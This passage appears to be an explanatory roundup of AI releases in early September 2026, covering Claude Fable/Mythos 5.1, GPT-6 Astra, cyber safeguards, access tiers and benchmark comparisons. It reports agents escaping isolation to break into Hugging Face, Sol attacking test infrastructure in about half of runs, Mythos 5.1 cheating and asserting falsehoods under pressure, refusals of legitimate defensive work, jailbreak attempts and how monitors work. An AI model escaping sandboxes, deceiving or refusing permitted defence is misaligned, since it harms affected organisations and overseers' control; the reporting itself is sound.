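# The First Week of September 2026 in AI: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and the Missing Gemini Flagship

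## The models released in the first week of September 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday 1 September 2026. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on Thursday. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. All of these models now have successors, so any claim that one of them led the field holds only for the date it was made.

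Fable 5.1 and Astra were frontier models, meaning their general capability was at or near the highest available at the time. Each was also its company's flagship, or most capable model. Gemini 3.8 Flash belonged to a cheaper class. Google uses the name Flash for its small, fast models and Pro for its larger ones. Shao (2026) noted in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the Gemini flagship was still missing.

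Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each reserved some abilities for vetted users, largely because a model that can find software vulnerabilities is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes its arrangement. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber alongside its public model, as a variant for trusted defenders with the same underlying intelligence, according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026). OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra was coming "soon" and that only a group of testers would at first get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Two days later, in the launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, it promised paying ChatGPT customers access to the model within days.

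| Date | Company | Release or announcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, for general use | Anthropic |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted US organisations | Anthropic |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Notice that Astra will arrive "soon" | OpenAI |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders | iClarified |
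| By 3 September | Meta | An update to its leading model | Axios |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, for a limited set of organisations | OpenAI |
| "Over the coming days" | OpenAI | Planned extension of Astra to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and to software developers | OpenAI |

Developers pay for these models by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Anthropic and OpenAI both list their new flagships at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

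Companies compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 24.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5. A score always depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, sets its memory and passes each step of its work back to it. Anthropic wrote in June that older Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even when the harness supplied extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that showed it only the screen. Playing a game from the screen is similar to computer use, the industry's term for a model operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

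### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the release, states that the two share "identical model weights." Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it produces. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a released model refuse or stop dangerous work. Anthropic had already published this when the newsletter Latent Space, in its launch-day issue *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* (2026), listed the claim that the two are the same model as plausible but unverified.

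The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor each exchange. If a user asks Fable 5.1 to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, a classifier flags the request and stops Fable from answering. One of Anthropic's Opus models, the next tier down, answers instead. Anthropic sets the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. As a result, people doing ordinary work sometimes get the weaker model.

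That switch shows up in test results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two models have identical weights, so the gap cannot reflect a difference in underlying ability. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, so an Opus model completed some of the flagged tasks. Anthropic wrote that this probably lowered the scores.

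Fable 5.1 was available to anyone from the first day, through Anthropic's products and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It could search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. Requests for penetration testing (a staged attack to find a system's weak points), exploits or vulnerability scans of compiled programs still went to Opus models, as did research and development questions in the life sciences.

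Anthropic described two ways to get access to Mythos 5.1. The Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. The Cyber Verification Program, for people who defend computer systems, was to add Mythos "in the near future." At launch, only a set of US organisations had direct access. Many more companies could use the model indirectly through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, and was available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

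Anthropic said Fable 5.1 improved most over Fable 5 in scientific and engineering work done through a command line, in computer use, and in long professional tasks that the model carries out on its own. In the announcement, the investment firm Millennium said the model had found the cause of a rare crash in its internal systems that its engineers had failed to explain for several years. The benchmark gains are better evidence than a customer's anecdote in a company's own announcement, although most of them came from Anthropic's own runs.

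Anthropic's findings on the model's conduct were more mixed than its announcement might lead a reader to expect. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside its test environment when a task was impossible, and it cheated less often in training. But Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall, its term for conduct such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, than in Claude Opus 5, which is more recent than Mythos 5. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When the harm seemed low, it more often followed instructions to assert things it had grounds to know were false.

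Much of the release dealt with complaints from customers. Anthropic estimated that typical work would cost about 25% less than on Fable 5, offered businesses new privacy terms, and reduced false alarms from the classifiers. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. For basic biology and medical questions, the reduction was 85% compared with the filters Fable 5 had at its June launch. Anthropic had since added the improved filters to Fable 5 as well, so the 85% is not an advantage of the new model over the old one. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

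### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run up to that point, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, at the company's Stargate site in Texas. Brockman called it the company's first run above that number in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. OpenAI also told reporters that, for the first time, it had given other AI models a significant role in supervising the training. It put computer use first among the model's abilities, and also described the model as an advance in software engineering, science, cybersecurity and professional work.

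OpenAI advertised Astra as a shift from recommending the next step to opening the program and taking it. Its examples included filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software. OpenAI also said the model could lay out a printed circuit board in the design program KiCad and fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement. Axios described a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court.

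Speed matters more in computer use than in conversation, because an assistant that takes an hour to fill in a form saves its user little time. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, OpenAI estimated in simulations that Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with roughly 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also advertised that tasks finished 1.9 times as fast on another test, Mind2Web. That figure is harder to interpret because it combines the more efficient model with a faster harness for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, which was updated at the same time. The launch post gave little support for the claim that Astra was the world's best model for computer use, since its table of computer-use scores had no figures for Fable 5.1, released two days earlier.

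Few people could check any of this on 3 September. The first users were organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme that gives vetted groups access to its models for cyber defence. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical threshold, the highest cybersecurity risk level in its policy for dangerous capabilities.

### The summer before the releases

In the summer before the September launches, governments and accidents had both disrupted release plans. Anthropic introduced the two-version arrangement on 9 June, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own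 non-citizen employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic wrote that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the fullest public explanation is the company's own. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. Its staff tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and they found the same vulnerabilities.

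Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it ran the right test, because a failure in the safeguards matters chiefly if it gives people something they cannot easily get elsewhere. Anthropic also reported that testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

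The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The model's new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. These false alarms added to the irritation that Anthropic was trying to relieve with Fable 5.1 two months later.

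OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. The US government asked it to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 Sol in its ordinary products and used it as the baseline for Astra.

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The agents, models that work on long tasks without step-by-step supervision, had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores models on turning known software flaws into working exploits. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was not involved, but that GPT-5.6 Sol was, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named and has since deactivated.

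Astra was still affected, because OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. In between, on 18 August, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which named Astra as a model that might reach the Critical threshold. Rumours had placed Astra's release earlier in the summer, so by the end of August people had been waiting for weeks.

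Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 before GPT-6 Astra, which the investor Gavin Baker called "quite a flex" in an X post that Axios quoted. Latent Space wrote that with Astra finally close, rival developers had a familiar window to win some attention, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were also on their way.

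## How OpenAI limited and then widened access to GPT-6 Astra

The restrictions on Astra go back to August 6, when OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in the model. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was out four weeks later, and by that weekend OpenAI had begun offering it to subscribers on a $20-a-month plan.

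### What the Critical rating means

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. In cybersecurity its two highest levels are High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find flaws that nobody has yet reported and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems and without human help.
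- It can devise a new attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish when a person supplies only a general goal.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model rated Critical. It had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. A Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because an attacker with access could misuse the model, and the model could also take harmful actions on its own while still inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face.

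OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In an April 2025 update to the framework, it said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. For Astra, OpenAI argued instead that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to permit a release. It released the model under the existing framework, which it had said needed extending. It was already rewriting that framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

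### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. The two-week training pause and the longer hold on its largest run overlapped with these pauses and were part of the same clean-up.

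After the Critical finding, OpenAI added restrictions specific to Astra. From 7 August it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet its new security requirements and monitored every use of Astra with tools. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that many Astra workloads were still paused while its engineers moved them to better isolated systems, giving priority to safety research. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

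Automated detectors check each token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to larger systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

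OpenAI had never announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how late it was. A spokesperson told Forlini only that the delay was "a certain number of weeks" (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). Without the delay, Astra would probably have reached the public before Claude Fable 5.1.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the delay might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic had pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the pledge in February 2026. It reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

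### The evidence behind the rating

Astra scored well above GPT-5.6 Sol on security benchmarks. OpenAI ran the exploit tests without the safeguards customers encounter, so the results measure the model's capabilities rather than what a subscriber could get from it.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 100% | 78.5% |
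| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, with 20 recently disclosed flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known software flaws into working exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a compiled program functions without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative of these results because the test uses publicly known flaws, which a model may have read about in training. OpenAI had the same worry, so it built the second test from flaws disclosed in the previous three months. Both models did far worse on it, but Astra's modest lead grew to a factor of seven. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

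Still, a benchmark that starts from known flaws cannot show that a model meets a definition about unknown ones. OpenAI relied instead on tests led by security experts, in which Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits for them. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to judge whether Astra's results meet that part of it.

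OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber makes the boundary look even more like a matter of judgement. OpenAI reported in August that it had used this model, a version of Sol trained for security work, to find more than 400 serious vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system, as well as critical flaws in a widely used database. It still rated the model High. Finding many new flaws is evidently not enough for the top rating, which depends on how much the model can do unaided and against how many kinds of well-defended target.

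### Safeguards and the government review

OpenAI justified releasing such a model partly by pointing to its refusals. In tests with prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% is a lot for a product as widely used as ChatGPT, but these prompts were deliberate attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and OpenAI runs separate classifiers as a backup to the model's own refusals. The model is also stricter with accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

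OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether Astra would act without permission by attacking the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem, as the agents had done in July. Astra never tried to, while Sol tried in 56% of runs according to OpenAI's account of 1 September, and in 48% according to its launch post two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that the company was monitoring all external use of Astra with tools. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action. For developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task ends. These monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI found harder to monitor in Astra than in Sol.

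OpenAI also submitted Astra to the US government before release, but very little is known about what that involved. Axios reported that, in early August, the administration had just briefed selected companies on a framework for evaluating new models. Those companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would conduct it or what would count as a national risk. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the model.

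By September the details of the arrangement were still not public. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) described it as a voluntary agreement between technology companies and the administration. Brockman told reporters that OpenAI had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government and called the relationship "a very good partnership." When they pressed him to explain the process, he declined, saying he did not want to misstate it.

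Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review changed anything. The government had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and 9to5Mac noted that Astra's release followed a similar pattern. However, OpenAI gave only its own reasons for limiting access to Astra.

### Who got Astra first, and what it would do for them

OpenAI limited Astra in two ways, which press coverage often treated as one. A queue determined who could use the model first, and a restriction on cyber tasks stayed in place after most paying customers had gained access.

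The confusion is understandable because both involved Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI had reorganised the programme on 10 August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). It has two tiers: Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser filters, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security research. Applicants for either tier must verify their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal undertakings. From 1 September, individual members also needed a physical security key to log in.

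Membership alone does not unlock everything. OpenAI tested how often its models would help with advanced requests such as developing exploits. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Daybreak Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Defenders had been complaining about high refusal rates across the industry, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, and Daybreak Blue barely reduced OpenAI's refusals for the most sensitive work.

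Accounts differ on who got access in the first stage on 3 September. OpenAI wrote of "a limited set of organizations," while Axios said they were organisations in "Daybreak Access." Forlini described them as enterprise customers, including Daybreak members, which fits the other evidence best. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said it was adding Astra to its product on launch day. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) named the design company Canva among the early users. Neither company is mainly a security business, although either could belong to Daybreak.

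Daybreak members got early access to Astra that day and could use it for common defensive work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses and repairing them. Astra would not build proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw can be used in an attack. Defenders rely on these demonstrations to decide which reported flaws need urgent repair, so the refusal made Astra less useful to them.

Only a small group of "alpha testers" got that. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that they were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI would not name the organisations. It planned to watch how the model performed for this group and then widen access through Daybreak Blue. In the launch post, it promised defenders less restrictive safeguards "in the coming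 weeks" so that they could confirm vulnerabilities, test proofs of concept and analyse malware.

| When | Who | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | Alpha testers, including the US government | Astra with its advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations, including Daybreak members | Astra, with advanced cyber tasks refused |
| From 4 September | ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers | The same restricted version |
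| From late 4 September, US time | ChatGPT Plus subscribers | The same restricted version, outside the ordinary chat window |
| Promised for "the coming weeks" | Approved defenders in Daybreak | Astra with looser cyber safeguards |

### The "messy rollout"

Subscribers read on Thursday that OpenAI had launched its best model ever, then found they could not use it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for that day introduced Astra but said it was "not yet generally available." Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for what he called a "messy rollout," according to The Verge's *Sam Altman apologizes for 'messy' GPT-6 Astra rollout*. OpenAI offered paying customers one usage reset, which they could save for later, for each day without Astra, counting from 3 September. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* noted that the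 offer came without a confirmed date for wider access.

On Friday 4 September, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was reaching Business customers and people on the Pro plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Customers on the $20 Plus plan were to follow. Erard (2026), in *OpenAI abre GPT-6 Astra a más usuarios de ChatGPT*, presented the opening to Pro as a response to users' criticism, though OpenAI had already promised that all of these plans would get access within days.

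Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, announced on 4 September that the rollout had reached Plus. Hall's update from that day reported that Plus customers were still waiting, and Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus'a geliyor*, reported the opening early on 5 September, European time. All three accounts fit if the Plus rollout began late on the 4th in the United States. Individual accounts then gained access gradually. *ChatGPT Astra Reaches Plus Subscribers for 20 US Dollars a Month* quotes OpenAI's warning that Plus and Business users might wait a few days, and describes a gradual opening to developers through the API and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. For Enterprise customers, OpenAI left Astra switched off until a company's administrator enabled it.

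Then Plus subscribers discovered that they could not use Astra in ChatGPT's Chat mode, a restriction that the launch post had not mentioned. ChatGPT now has separate modes for conversation (Chat), longer agentic jobs (Work) and programming (Codex). According to OpenAI's help pages, Plus included Astra in Work and Codex, but only the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans included it in Chat, where it is called GPT-6 Pro. OpenAI also limited its use in Chat to 50 messages a week on the $100 plan and 200 on the $200 plan.

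A long-standing Plus subscriber argued in *Clarification Needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that a normal reader would take OpenAI's promise of Astra to "all" Plus users to include the chat window where customers had kept years of conversations and projects. Other customers replied with conflicting theories about whether Chat access would follow. OpenAI had not answered by 7 September, according to Notebookcheck. The complaint is fair. The promise was literally true if access through Work and Codex counts, but OpenAI could have stated the limit in a sentence.

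### Safety and computing capacity

OpenAI said it staged the release because it wanted to be careful with a model this capable of cyberattacks and needed time to add computing capacity for what a spokesperson described to Forlini as "a very large model." Safety explains the restriction on cyber tasks well, but it explains the queue less well. One day is too short to learn much about misuse from the first customers, and the version subscribers then received had the same kind of cyber restrictions.

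The rules for Plus are also better explained by scarce capacity, or a wish to sell the more expensive plans, than by concern about safety. Plus subscribers could use Astra in Work and Codex but not in the chat window. Astra can run code and operate other software in those two modes, so it can do more damage there than in an ordinary conversation. If safety had been OpenAI's main concern, it would have had little reason to open them and keep chat closed. Work and Codex also draw on a metered allowance, which lets OpenAI control how much computing each customer uses.

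### How Anthropic divided access

When Anthropic introduced its two-version arrangement in June, its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative." By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly the same limits for ordinary customers. Fable 5.1 and Astra would look for weaknesses in source code but would not write exploits.

Anthropic had no queue for Fable 5.1, and customers can tell from its two names which version is on offer. OpenAI used a single name for every version, so a reader who heard that "Astra" had gone to Daybreak could easily assume that this meant the full cyber model. An Opus model may still answer a request that is blocked on Fable 5.1, whereas Astra refuses or its monitor halts the task. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitor might sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work with no direct connection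 to cybersecurity.

Both designs burden defenders who have not been vetted in advance. In July, while OpenAI's agents were inside its systems, Hugging Face turned to Anthropic's models for help responding to the attack, but they refused, Forlini reported. The company had to use an open-source Chinese model instead.

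## The benchmark scores OpenAI and Anthropic published

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the "world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work." Two days later OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and also called it the best model for software engineering to date. The companies contradict each other on software engineering, but the two quoted claims could in principle both be true, because Anthropic's covers two kinds of work and OpenAI's covers intelligence in general.

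On 1 September Anthropic could compare Fable 5.1 only with models that were already public, and it compared well. Anthropic cited several tests that outside companies had run. On CursorBench, a set of coding tasks from the makers of the Cursor programming tool, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 67.2%. On FrontierSWE v2, where a single engineering job can take a model close to 20 hours, Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1 and Sol 0.32. The closest competitor was often Anthropic's own Opus 5, which beat Fable 5.1 on some tests, including one of programming problems that come with screenshots (59.4% to 54.7%). So even the milder claim in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, that these were Anthropic's own most advanced models for this work, is true only overall.

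### Astra against Fable 5.1

Anthropic's tables predate Astra, so the direct comparison comes from OpenAI's launch post. The post covers 27 tests, not counting cybersecurity, alignment and the composite indices, which combine several tests into one number. Fable 5.1 has a score on 14 of the 27, and Astra is ahead on 13 of those 14.

| Test | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Who produced the Fable 5.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
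| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6% | 87.8% | Not stated |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 52.6% | Anthropic, 10 trials per task |
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | 84.3% | Anthropic, five runs on a sample of 1,000 files |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% | The benchmark's leaderboard, private tasks |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | Anthropic, five trials |
| Database migration | 63.9% | 57.8% | OpenAI, internal test |
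| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 58.1% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 90.0% | ARC Prize |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | Anthropic, medium effort |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% | Not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | Anthropic, 15 trials per task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 97.5% | ARC Prize |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | Anthropic, medium effort |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | Anthropic |

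OpenAI ran most of the GPT tests itself, in its research environment or through its API. It reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. OpenAI put charts of five tests, not including Humanity's Last Exam, at the top of its post, and Astra led on all five.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of the research group Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI said Astra had saturated it, meaning that the best scores are now so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates the best models. The scores are consistent with a set of 41 problems, of which Astra would have solved 40 and Fable 5.1 36, so Astra's ten-point lead is probably a difference of four problems. In a copy of the post from 10 September, OpenAI had also raised the older Fable 5's score from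 87.8% to 90.2%, which would put it one problem ahead of Fable 5.1.

OpenAI published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had just lowered the best proven limit from 246 to 240. The proof is better evidence of Astra's mathematical ability than a test on which models already score near the maximum.

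In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model receives a written instruction and a command line, and hidden tests check the files it produces. Scientists wrote the 70 tasks from their own research workflows. Anthropic put the standard error of its scores, the typical size of a chance deviation, at 3.5 to 4.5 points, so Astra's 12-point lead is too large to dismiss as chance.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 works in a similar way, with 66 tasks ranging from physics simulation to formal proofs, but Astra's lead on it is roughly the size of the standard error, about 2 points. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, scored 60.9%, higher than Astra. OpenAI used Mythos scores in the Fable columns for two other tests, and if it had done so here, Anthropic would have led. Fable's 55.8% is still the relevant score for someone choosing a product, because most customers couldn't use Mythos.

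AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests office work. The model gets one instruction inside a simulated company, such as a change to its sales process, and has to find the right functions among 47 applications, follow the company's policy documents and ignore planted distractions. It passes a task only if every required change is correct. Astra passed only 41.4% of the tasks, but that is clearly ahead of Fable 5.1 and more than double Sol's 18.1%. That lead is the best evidence in the table against Anthropic's claim to lead in knowledge work.

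### The coding tests

FrontierCode, from Devin's maker Cognition, has 150 tasks drawn from real changes to open-source software and measures whether a project could accept the model's code without changes. On the Main version, Astra beat Fable 5.1 but came just behind Fable 5 (53.5%) and Opus 5 (53.4%). On the Extended version, it scored 64.5% to Fable 5's 64.9%. Latent Space quoted Cognition's summary that Astra came within 0.4 points of Fable 5 at 64% lower cost.

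The instructions differed too. OpenAI told Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files, both of which FrontierCode penalises. OpenAI described the message as similar to the one in its coding product and not optimised for the test. Anthropic had found that Fable 5.1 lost points at high effort by making small changes nobody had asked for, such as an extra comment in a neighbouring file. An instruction to be brief reduced the problem, but Anthropic reported its scores without one. The 2.4-point lead is hard to credit to the model when only Astra was given instructions of this kind.

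Astra had a larger lead on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch. Anthropic objected that some hidden tests accept only one way of solving a task and fail equally good code. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%, almost level with Astra and six points above Fable 5.1. The benchmark is a poor guide to which flagship is the better programmer if a Flash model can beat one of them by that much. Together, the coding results support calling Astra one of the best coding models of early September, but not OpenAI's claim that it was the best.

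### Humanity's Last Exam and the choice of examiner

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, chosen to be hard even for specialists and difficult to look up. "With tools" means the model may search the web and run code. Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by almost eight points and also scored below Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic reported 60.9% for Fable 5.1 without tools, more than Astra scored with them.

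Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had Opus 5 check the transcripts for leaked answers, which it marked wrong. These precautions could only lower Anthropic's score. OpenAI did not describe its run in the post's footnotes, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap.

Scores on HealthBench Professional, which uses 525 conversations written by physicians, can vary depending on who runs and grades the test. OpenAI tested Fable 5.1 itself, used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers and reported 58.1%. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader and reported 62.1%. The two results for the same model differ by 4 points, compared with Astra's lead of 5.3 points. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5 were also higher than OpenAI's.

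Access to tools can change a score even more. BenchCAD asks a model to write code that reproduces an industrial part from pictures of it. Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% when it could run code and inspect its work, and 43.7% when it couldn't. OpenAI noted that Anthropic had made three changes to this test. Two corrected faults in the original, and the benchmark's maintainers have since adopted both.

### The blank cells

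On the other 13 tests OpenAI gave no score for Fable 5.1.

| Area | Tests with no Fable 5.1 score |
|---|---|
| Computer use | Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, ScreenSpot-Pro |
| Professional work | BrowseComp, OpenScore String Quartets, OpenAI's internal design and data science tasks |
| Life sciences | GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench, LifeSciBench |
| Long documents | Two versions of OpenAI's MRCR test |
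| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-3 |

A blank cell doesn't show which model is better. For the life sciences, OpenAI explained that the Fable models refuse most of the questions. Those refusals matter to a biologist choosing a subscription, but they don't show how well the underlying model knows biology. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own biology problems, using Sol as the OpenAI model for comparison.

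The missing OSWorld 2.0 score for Fable 5.1 is the most important omission, because it bears on OpenAI's claim to lead in computer use. The test gives a model long tasks to complete with mouse and keyboard on a live Linux desktop, and awards partial credit for completed steps. Anthropic had published a score of 77.9% for Fable 5.1, well above Astra's 72.6%. OpenAI left out Anthropic's score because Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading, whereas Astra's score came from an offline subset under the official settings.

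OpenAI was right not to compare those two numbers directly. Opus 5's scores allow a rough conversion, since it scored 75.4% on Anthropic's version and 70.2% on the offline subset. If Fable 5.1 lost the same 5.2 points, it would score 72.7%, level with Astra. This estimate is crude because the change of tasks may not affect both models equally, but it leaves no reason to assume that Astra was ahead.

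### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

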